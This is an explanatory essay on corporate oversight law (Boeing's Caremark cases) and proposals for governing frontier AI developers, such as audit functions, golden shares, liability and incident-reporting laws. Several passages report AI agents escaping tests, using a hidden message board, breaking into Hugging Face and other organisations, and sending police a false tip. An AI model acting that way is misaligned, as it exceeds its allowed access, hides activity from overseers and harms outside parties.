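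### Twenty-five days to a first discussion

Before the first crash, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk but concentrated on finance. The board did not regularly discuss safety, and no rule required managers to report on it. Some managers knew of concerns about the 737 MAX, but these did not reach the directors, who heard mostly good news.

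The board first discussed the Indonesian crash on 23 November 2018, 25 days after it happened, in an optional telephone call. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and board chair, had assured directors that the plane was safe. In February 2019 the board decided to delay any investigation of its own until regulators had finished theirs. Airlines were still flying the model when a second one crashed a month later.

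The board then moved faster. In April it set up a temporary committee to examine how Boeing designed and built aircraft. Later that year it created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, removed Muilenburg as chairman, and then removed him as chief executive.

The directors seem to have assumed that Boeing's engineers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, were taking care of safety. There is no sign that the directors wanted to sell a dangerous plane.

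### Caremark, Marchand and the case against Boeing's directors

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about serious problems reaches them. Delaware's supreme court adopted the standard in 2006. Directors can breach it by utterly failing to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring what it shows them.

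A breach of the duty to watch over safety counts as disloyalty rather than carelessness. This makes a breach harder to prove, but it also means that the usual Delaware charter clause shielding directors from liability for carelessness does not apply.

For two decades such claims rarely got past a motion to dismiss. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided in June 2019, improved the plaintiffs' chances. In 2015 a listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Blue Bell's managers followed food safety regulations at least nominally, and inspectors visited its plants. But the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it.

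Delaware's supreme court let the suit proceed. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own system for monitoring it. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) argues that this was not a major change, because directors had needed some reporting system since 1996. Even so, a board could no longer defend itself by citing managers' and regulators' work on the company's most serious risk if none of that work was reported to the directors.

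Boeing's directors were in much the same position as Blue Bell's. Zurn found that they might be liable both for having no system to monitor safety before the first crash and for ignoring the crash itself, an obvious warning. In 2019 the lead director falsely told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the first crash. Zurn treated such statements as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

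### Who received the $237.5 million

In November 2021, the directors agreed to settle the case before trial for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid the full amount. It was the largest settlement ever in a Delaware oversight case, according to a co-lead plaintiff's statement cited in The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021).

The settlement money went to Boeing because the suit was "derivative", meaning that shareholders sued on the company's behalf for harm done to it. The shareholders' lawyers asked for nearly $30 million of the money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. The rest came to roughly 35 cents per Boeing share. The families of the dead received nothing from the settlement and had to rely on their own lawsuits and on compensation that Boeing promised in a deal with federal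 prosecutors.

The settlement also required changes to how Boeing supervised safety. The company had to:

- keep an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, with a safety organisation inside Boeing that reports to it;
- have at least three directors with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety;
- keep the jobs of chief executive and chair separate; and
- create an ombudsperson programme for engineers who work at Boeing on the FAA's behalf.

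Boeing had already made several of these changes in 2019, so the settlement partly turned voluntary reforms into binding ones.

### Why most of these suits fail

A company's board normally decides whether to pursue the company's legal claims. Shareholders who want to bypass the board must show that at least half of the directors cannot judge the matter impartially, usually because those directors would probably be found liable themselves. They must do so with specific facts before they can question witnesses or demand documents in court.

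This makes the right to inspect company records crucial, as K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) points out. In 2025 Delaware restricted most inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so informal emails, which helped show how Boeing's directors reacted to the first crash, are now harder to get.

The shareholders must also show bad faith. Wachtell Lipton wrote in a note on a later Boeing case that even gross negligence is not enough. Directors who try to supervise a danger but do it badly will usually win.

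Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026 that an $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to reach trial. The trial began in July 2025, and the case settled on the second day. Both sides often have reason to settle, because insurers will generally pay a settlement but may refuse to pay once a court has found bad faith. Directors therefore seldom lose any of their own money.

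### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The accident could have been much worse if someone had been sitting beside the hole.

A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with faulty rivets. Boeing's workers removed four bolts to open the plug and replace the rivets, then closed the plug without putting the bolts back. None of the workers on duty had experience with door plugs. They made no record of removing the bolts, and nobody inspected the work.

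Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed the case in August 2026. Her opinion in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a board very different from the one in the earlier case.

| | Crash of October 2018 | Door-plug accident of January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
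| Safety on the board's agenda | No regular discussion | Every meeting |
| Reports of serious incidents | No set procedure | Within 24 hours or as soon as practicable |
| First discussion afterwards | 25 days later, attendance optional | Safety committee met within a day |
| Suit against the directors | Went ahead, then settled | Dismissed |

Managers had told the board about the inexperienced workers, defects from Spirit, repairs to faulty parts and poor record-keeping behind the accident, and about their plans to deal with these problems. The shareholders argued that these reports were dozens of red flags. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose law firm represents Boeing, reports that Zurn agreed with the company that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". None of the reports indicated that the company was breaking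 the law or heading for a disaster, and many had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

The dismissal makes legal sense, because directors would have good reason to ask for fewer detailed safety reports if those reports could be used to prove disloyalty. But together the two Boeing rulings reward a board for receiving information, whether or not the factory improves. Federal investigators found "systemic nonconformance issues" behind the accident, and an FAA audit listed 97 alleged rule violations.

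Nineteen days after the accident, the FAA in effect limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 planes a month. The board could have imposed such a limit itself in 2023, when it knew that many experienced workers had left. Boeing did adjust or delay some of its production targets, which Zurn counted in the directors' favour. Nobody can say how many accidents the new committee prevented, so this one does not prove that the reforms failed. The clearest improvement was that the directors reacted faster after something went wrong.

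### Is an AI catastrophe a central risk in the law's sense?

According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by May 2026. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control seem central to the leading developers' business, in the ordinary sense of the word, and the developers would find it hard to argue otherwise in court because they publish safety frameworks about these dangers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that a board could be in a position like Blue Bell's if AI agents ran much of the company's operations and no system reported their risks to the directors.

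Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* is more cautious. It considers AI systems that can, with little human approval, rewrite the code or training methods they use to improve. The post calls the safety of such systems a "plausible candidate" for mission-critical treatment but notes that *Marchand* concerned immediate physical danger in a regulated industry. Delaware's courts have not automatically applied the same reasoning to software.

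The main obstacle is that courts distinguish business risk from breaking the law. In 2020 hackers used the software company SolarWinds to break into its customers' networks, including those of federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity and lost. The court said that deciding how much to spend on stopping criminals is a business judgement where no law sets a standard. It added that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though it could imagine liability in an extreme case.

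Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* cites the SolarWinds ruling to suggest that directors' duty of oversight might still cover a risk outside binding law if the company depends heavily on the technology and voluntary standards call for action. This reading is optimistic, since the shareholders lost that case.

On this reasoning, misuse would be harder to bring within the duty than loss of control. A customer who uses a model to design a weapon is, like the SolarWinds hackers, an outside criminal whom the company failed to stop. But if a model escapes its developer's control and attacks another company, the attack comes from the developer's own system, and the developer may itself have broken the law.

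California's SB 53 narrows this difference by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. These risks include misuse and loss of control that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Directors who knowingly let their company break its own framework would therefore be tolerating a violation of law, which is the strongest basis for an oversight claim.

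Each developer, however, writes its own framework. A precise promise to stop training under certain conditions gives shareholders something to enforce, so lawyers who want to protect directors have a reason to recommend vague wording. The Stanford post also warns that failing to file a report under SB 53 would not by itself prove bad faith.

### What directors would need to receive and record

A developer's directors need a reliable way to hear bad news, though they don't need to understand every technical detail. The Stanford post recommends a regular set of documents covering how the system can change itself, who approves those changes, what logs exist, how staff would respond to an incident and whether the company is complying with SB 53. If a model can erase or alter its own logs, managers can't give directors reliable reports.

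Directors may rely on experts, but not blindly. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) mainly discusses boards that use AI to monitor their companies, but the same rule would apply to a developer's board that receives a safety report written by the people who want to release the model, or partly by the model itself. Directors should periodically ask whether their trust in these sources is still reasonable, and keep a record of the answers.

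A board's records matter a great deal in court. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to make someone responsible for each central risk, set rules for passing on warnings, and document at the time how directors dealt with them. To be useful to an AI developer's directors and the public, minutes would need to record which tests a model failed, what the directors asked, who disagreed and why the board allowed the release, rather than just that the board "discussed safety".

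Many developers had not taken even the first of these steps by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they had a board risk committee explicitly responsible for AI safety. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25%. Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee by October 2026. Meta's safety framework gives the board no say over releases. Its directors may receive reports that outsiders have not seen, but if they do not, the board would look much like Boeing's in 2018.

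The Hugging Face break-in shows why a committee is not enough. Even the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July server crash did not know about the agents' message board. Boeing's rule that the safety committee must be told of serious incidents within about a day might have helped, but only if it covered near misses and someone recognised the agents' messages as a near miss.

A shareholder who sued OpenAI's directors over the break-in would probably lose. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, so it would be hard to argue that the directors had no system for overseeing safety, and no public evidence shows that they saw a warning and ignored it.

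### Whom the duty protects

Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company, so a suit requires a loss to the company. The Hugging Face attack harmed another firm and cost OpenAI fairly little, so OpenAI's shareholders would have little to recover even if they could prove bad faith. After a near miss, they may have nothing to recover. The Boeing crashes cost the company billions of dollars, so the interests of shareholders and passengers coincided afterward. A developer whose model does slow or untraceable harm to outsiders may never face such a loss.

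The duty is easier to enforce in some respects than the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, since shareholders need no minimum stake to bring an oversight claim. It also covers senior executives. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers must report red flags in their own areas to the board, so a developer's head of research could be liable for concealing a red flag. But people injured by an AI system cannot sue under the duty.

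Shareholders cannot always use the duty in open court either. SpaceX's arbitration rule, for example, would probably keep a case like Boeing's private.

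## Proposals for changing how AI developers are governed

Delaware law requires directors to set up some system for learning about their company's most serious risks, but it lets them choose the design, and only shareholders can challenge a bad one. Lawyers and researchers have proposed better designs. Some would go further and change who controls a developer or who pays for the harm it causes. California, New York and the European Union have enacted a few of the milder proposals.

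### Auditors who work for the board

Most listed companies have an internal audit function, a team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to management. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers need one for safety. Part-time directors know mostly what executives tell them, and internal auditors can tell them how far to trust executives' estimates of risk.

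Auditors would check whether the developer had skipped tests for some dangerous abilities, whether laboratory results hold up in real use, and whether the people judging the results also wanted to release the model. They could also sit in on meetings and read documents to find out whether the developer follows its safety framework. Employees could bring them concerns in confidence.

An audit team might well have helped OpenAI's old board. An auditor with access to the records of the committee that reviewed GPT-4 could have found out in an afternoon that the committee had approved only one of the three additions Altman said were approved. Schuett, writing before the 2026 trial evidence, thought it was hard to say whether auditors would have changed anything.

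Senior managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors who are supposed to check them, and few people understand both auditing and AI. Auditors also cause delay. Schuett guesses that they could have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, but argues that rushing can cost more. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That loss is a better argument for catching errors that everyone will see than for catching rare dangers.

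As of 2024, Schuett had found no frontier developer with an internal audit function. Anthropic had a team that tried to show how the company's safety methods could fail, which covers part of the technical work of internal audit. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should now have something close to the full function.

### Safety committees and ethics boards

Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board, based on the audit committees that listed companies already have. Three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, would recommend compliance rules and order regular audits. They accept that this would cost young companies money they need for building models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify the expense.

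They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, could publish a list of willing candidates. This seems a poor choice, since the committee exists partly to resist investors. A larger problem is that a state's corporate law governs only companies incorporated there. A Delaware rule would not bind SpaceX, a Texas corporation, and other developers could reincorporate in another state.

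Experts also probably should not fill every seat. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023) calls for directors with "cognitive distance" from the people who build AI, so that they see its risks differently. According to Board Agenda, he suspects that the board that dismissed Altman had too little of this distance because it contained so many AI experts, and that the business people who replaced them might have too little as well. A committee with one or two specialists and some experienced outsiders would probably ask better questions than three researchers from the same small field.

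No state has adopted the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have created safety committees voluntarily, though Anthropic's had no AI specialist in October 2026.

Ethics boards are groups of outside advisers, and most have had little power. DeepMind's board reportedly met once. Google announced an advisory council in March 2019 and scrapped it within about ten days, after employees protested against one of its members. The police equipment company Axon had a more active board, which in 2022 advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. When the chief executive announced such drones anyway, nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations worked because they were public and embarrassing, but advisers who resign lose their means of influencing later decisions.

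Meta's Oversight Board, which is funded by a trust, can issue binding decisions that overrule the company on whether a particular post stays up. A company can evidently let outsiders make final decisions when little is at stake for the company. No frontier developer has given an ethics board final authority over whether to release a model.

### Writing down who can say no

Outsiders usually cannot tell who at an AI developer has the authority to stop a dangerous project. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each developer publish a "governance map" showing who can halt a training run or a release, who can override that person, and which body is informed.

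Another proposal is a decision register. Before an important decision takes effect, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name, while an outside supervisor would hold the evidence and the challengers' names in confidence so that junior staff could object safely.

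Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to reply with pleasant generalities, so they require each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop mechanism that the company has used or tested under independent observation. They say a company that has never stopped anything should admit it. They would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge than how many projects the company halted, because frequent halts may mean that earlier controls are weak.

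OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating it "Critical" for cyberattacks. The main question about the release is whether the Safety and Security Committee had to approve it, whether the committee did, and on what conditions. The map and the register would have answered this publicly, without revealing anything about how the model works.

Developers would also publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The two figures would show whether checking was falling behind, but not whether a model was safe. At OpenAI in 2026, the first signs that test agents were reaching the internet appeared about two months before the company understood them.

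In a later stage, an independent supervisor inside each developer could stop any action on a short list, such as very large training runs or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. All the developers would pay the supervisors through a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor. This arrangement would require a contract and eventually a law, because a developer could otherwise withdraw when stopping an action would be expensive.

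There is little evidence for these ideas. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, but they chose them as illustrations, so the list cannot show how often such mechanisms fail. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. The researchers concede that a person named on the record may choose the option that is easiest to defend, even if it is not the safest.

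In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

An even smaller step would be for companies to publish the agreements they already have. Anthropic took about three years to publish its trust agreement, and OpenAI still keeps its safety committee's contract secret. A company may fear that opponents would use such documents to find where to apply pressure, and it has good reason to withhold prices and customers' names, but neither concern justifies hiding the rules on who can dismiss whom.

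### Golden shares, new directors and companies without owners

A golden share carries a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits. British governments kept golden shares in Rolls-Royce and other companies they privatised in the 1980s, mainly to prevent foreign takeovers. A trust or public body could hold one in an AI developer and use it to block a sale, a change of purpose or a dangerous release. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation already hold special shares, but these mainly let them choose directors. A veto over releases would let trustees block a release themselves, without having to find directors who agree with them.

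The holder of a golden share may care about something other than safety. In June 2025 the American government obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of its sale to a Japanese rival. Within about three months, officials invoked it to keep a steel mill in Illinois running. Protecting jobs is a reasonable aim for a government, but a government with a veto at an AI developer might use it to demand faster military work, much as the Dutch state pressed its East India Company to fight harder.

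No government is known to hold a golden share in a frontier AI developer. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman has floated giving the American government a 5% stake in OpenAI. An ordinary stake would give the government a reason to want OpenAI to grow, but no power to block the company's decisions.

Giving employees board seats would add directors who may notice dangers before anyone else. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give staff half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives, though the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties. But employee seats can achieve little. At Volkswagen, staff held half the seats and the state of Lower Saxony had a fifth of the votes, enough to block major decisions, yet the company cheated on diesel emissions tests for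 years. These directors may not have known about the cheating, but they had joined the board mainly to defend jobs and factories.

Anthropic lets employees vote on one of the trust's four choices of director, but employees of AI developers have a further reason to favour growth because they own shares. Ordinary citizens, perhaps chosen by lot, would not have that incentive, though they would depend heavily on managers for information. So far, the public has only been consulted. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model but gave them no authority over the company.

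DeepMind's founders once considered the company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders, but no frontier AI developer has adopted it. Britain has tried it on its railways. Railtrack, a listed company, owned the tracks when a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield in 2000 and killed four people. Network Rail, a company limited by guarantee with about 100 members, replaced it in 2002. Network Rail had no shareholders expecting dividends, but it also could not sell shares, so it borrowed more than £30 billion with the government's backing. In 2014 official statisticians reclassified it as part of the public sector. A frontier AI developer would need much more money than Network Rail borrowed, and could hardly survive in this form without a state behind it.

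### Shares for the whole world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep investors and try to attract far more of them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more companies building AGI under government regulation, with shares that people and governments worldwide can buy. In the fullest version, any single country could own up to perhaps 20% of a listed American "AGI Corp". The US government could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes.

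Bostrom suggests backing up that promise with technology. Each of several countries would hold a secret cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a threshold of four messages, the machines would stop only if at least six countries stayed silent. A government that seized the company would then risk seizing computers that did not work.

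The case for the model is mostly practical. Property law is old and well tested, whereas negotiating a new international body would take years. Powerful people who own shares have a reason to defend the company against seizure, and foreign rivals may race less hard if they stand to profit from an American success.

Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than an American state project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a fraction *p* of the world's people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged to them alone would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is only slightly more equal, though taxes on the profits would spread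 the money further.

The alternatives are named after earlier projects. A "Manhattan Project" would belong to one government, a "CERN" would be a joint international laboratory, and an "Intelsat" would resemble the consortium of states that built a satellite network and voted largely according to their investment. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* rates them all, based partly on Bostrom's paper and partly on original judgement.

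| | Open Global Investment, one company | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat | Present arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to today's developers | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Who shares in benefits and control | Investors, host government | Host government | All governments | All governments | Investors, heads of developers |
| Time to set up | Months | Years | Years | Years | None |
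| Concentration of power | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Ability to enforce safety standards | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | Low |

The model therefore rates lower on safety than every government project and higher than only the present arrangement, so it is appealing only if the government projects are not feasible.

Bostrom's argument is weakest where it treats shares as if they brought control. His illustration includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If these made up 1% of the stock and the rest carried one vote per share, their holders would have 91% of the votes. When SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026, after the paper appeared, ownership came closer to Bostrom's ideal, but the buyers got almost no say. Musk has also pledged a SpaceX share to every American child, which would spread the money but leave him in charge.

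Making influential people shareholders may also make a company harder to regulate, because investors who would resist its seizure would probably resist expensive safety rules too. In the 1770s, a large proportion of British members of Parliament owned stock in the East India Company, and Parliament was slow to restrain it.

Other critics doubt that any government could credibly promise not to seize such a company. Bostrom replies that investors still trust the United States to honour its financial commitments. The writer Wei Dai objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom thinks it could be wrong to punish people financially for following the rules of their time. He prefers moral blame, but would accept higher taxes as long as they stayed well below 100%. Others object that the model does nothing about rogue AI or misuse.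 Bostrom, who calls the model "basically the status quo", answers that governments can add rules. That is true, but the safety would then come from the rules, which could apply to developers with any kind of owner.

### Shareholders who pay for the harm

In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should pay for injuries that their company cannot cover, each in proportion to the shares they own. Lenders can demand higher interest from a company with few assets, but strangers whom it injures had no chance to bargain.

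Unlike double liability, this rule would have stopped the owners in the earlier example of a $100 billion developer that might cause $500 billion of harm. The owners would face the whole loss, so their expected result in billions of dollars would be 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 500 = −6, the same as society's. A saver with $10,000 of the stock would lose it and owe another $40,000. A founder who owned 42% of the company, as Musk does at SpaceX, would owe 42% of the shortfall.

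The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that shares would move to people who could not pay or whom the courts could not reach. Hansmann and Kraakman had proposed placing the liability on whoever held the shares when managers learned that claims were likely, so that shareholders could not escape it by selling just before the lawsuits arrived. That rule does not help if foreign funds with few assets already held the shares by then.

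Small investors would also resent huge bills for decisions they had no part in, as bank shareholders did in the 1930s. Another law professor, Nina Mendelson, proposed in 2002 that only controlling shareholders should be liable. Her proposal would suit companies like SpaceX and Meta, where one person controls the company and has a large fortune to lose. It would work badly at OpenAI, whose controlling shareholder is a charity with most of its wealth in OpenAI stock.

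Until 1931, California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings. No American state now has a general rule like this for injuries to the public, and investors would surely oppose bringing it back.

### Insurance and near misses

Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money and give an insurer a reason to inspect the developer. American nuclear operators already work under such a system. But commercial insurers would cover only about $20 billion for one AI company, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

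The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed combining insurance with punitive damages for small accidents that could have been enormous ones. Suppose a reckless test has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage and a 0.001% chance of causing $5 trillion, which nobody could pay. The possible catastrophe adds $50 million to the expected harm. If the developer pays only when the small accident happens, the court must add $5 billion in punitive damages ($50 million ÷ 0.01) for the developer's expected liability to match the expected harm.

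Punitive damages of this kind are an attractive way to make a company pay for danger before the worst happens, but a court would have to estimate a probability that experts cannot agree on. The award in the example is also 500 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more will be constitutional. None of the new AI laws in California, New York or the EU requires developers to insure against catastrophe.

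### Certification in exchange for protection from suits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes reducing developers' liability as a reward for meeting privately set safety standards. A government commission would license private organisations to set the standards. A developer could choose one of these organisations and submit to a yearly audit. If it passed, nobody could sue it under tort law (the law of wrongful injuries) for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

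Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI. Judges and juries without expertise would set the standards, in whatever order cases arrived, and plaintiffs would sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. Victims receive only about half of what courts award, compared with 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. Ball also notes that nobody can sue the telephone company for a fraud committed by telephone. The analogy is imperfect because a telephone company can't make its network block fraud, while AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and can do it well or badly.

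The protection would not cover a developer's own accidents. Ball's example is an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and defrauds people. A year later, in a similar incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ball's plan would have left OpenAI fully liable for it.

Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the commission could withdraw a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer that certifier had approved would immediately lose protection. Careful companies would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. If one certifier covered the three largest developers, a commission would hesitate to remove protection from all three because one was at fault.

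Victims could also end up with nothing, since the customer who misused the model may have no money. Ball would allow lawmakers to limit the protection, for instance to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. That would improve the proposal considerably, because developers would remain liable for the worst disasters. In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar bill, SB 813, but the legislature did not pass it that year.

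### What the law already requires inside the company

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all regulate how developers organise themselves, but none specifies who should own a developer or elect its directors. The table gives their main terms as of December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
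| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which has allowed fines for these developers since August 2026 |
| Responsibility for risk | Published framework must describe internal governance | Broadly as in California | Company assigns oversight, management and independent checking of risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
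| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff, requires an anonymous channel | Relies on general labour law | EU whistleblower law applies, and companies must remind staff of their policy |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European code has the most far-reaching provisions on boards. It calls on developers to assign oversight of the gravest risks to a board committee or another independent body, and to have someone such as a head of internal audit check whether the company's methods work. Schuett's proposal has thus become part of a recognised way to comply with European law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act but can show compliance in other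 ways.

California's rules on whistleblowers are more specific. A large developer must let employees report dangers anonymously, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and pass reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, that director does not receive it. Meta and Anthropic lack a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and this rule partly makes up for that. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices unusual network traffic might not be covered.

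The definition of an incident is also narrow. California requires a report when stolen model weights or a loss of control leads to death or injury, when a catastrophic risk materialises, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in that way, which is open to legal dispute.

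The American federal government has mostly left AI developers to regulate themselves. But after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder, the White House announced that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm. According to VandeHei and Allen, it warned that "this notification and remediation process is not optional," only weeks after President Trump had endorsed voluntary oversight.

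### Can company governance replace regulation?

Two weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI, Tallarita argued that a company serious about a social purpose must restrain its executives as well as its investors, and that no one had yet designed a structure that could reliably withstand the profit motive. Making directors independent is not enough, because independence gives them no reason to pursue the mission. He suggested outside scrutiny of their decisions and rewards tied to social goals. He thought private governance was most likely to work if safety became profitable. But once an AI system was out of control, it would be too late for even a careful board to shut it down. In his view, good corporate governance could help for a while, but governments would have to do the rest.

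Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also stresses the "enduring importance" of outside regulation and warns against letting corporations undermine it. His view carries some weight because he spent two decades as a judge deciding what boards may do.

Much of what has happened since 2023 supports Tallarita's argument. Developers with very different structures have retreated from their promises to pause, and xAI seems to have restricted Grok's image tool in response to governments rather than directors or shareholders. Unlike a company's charter, a law can also bind every developer in a market, so that a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one.

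Regulators, however, rely mostly on what companies tell them. The deadlines in the new laws start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly has less to report. After OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. If Anthropic had not kept those records and decided to search them, regulators would probably never have heard of the break-ins.

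Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that even a supervisor with the power to stop a project will depend on the developer for access and expertise. Regulation therefore needs good governance inside companies, including reliable logs, auditors who can go to the board, and employees who can report a danger without losing their jobs. A law can require all of these, and the European code already includes some of them.

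Good information does not guarantee that a regulator will act. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. The regulator had used many of its powers by then, but not the strongest ones.
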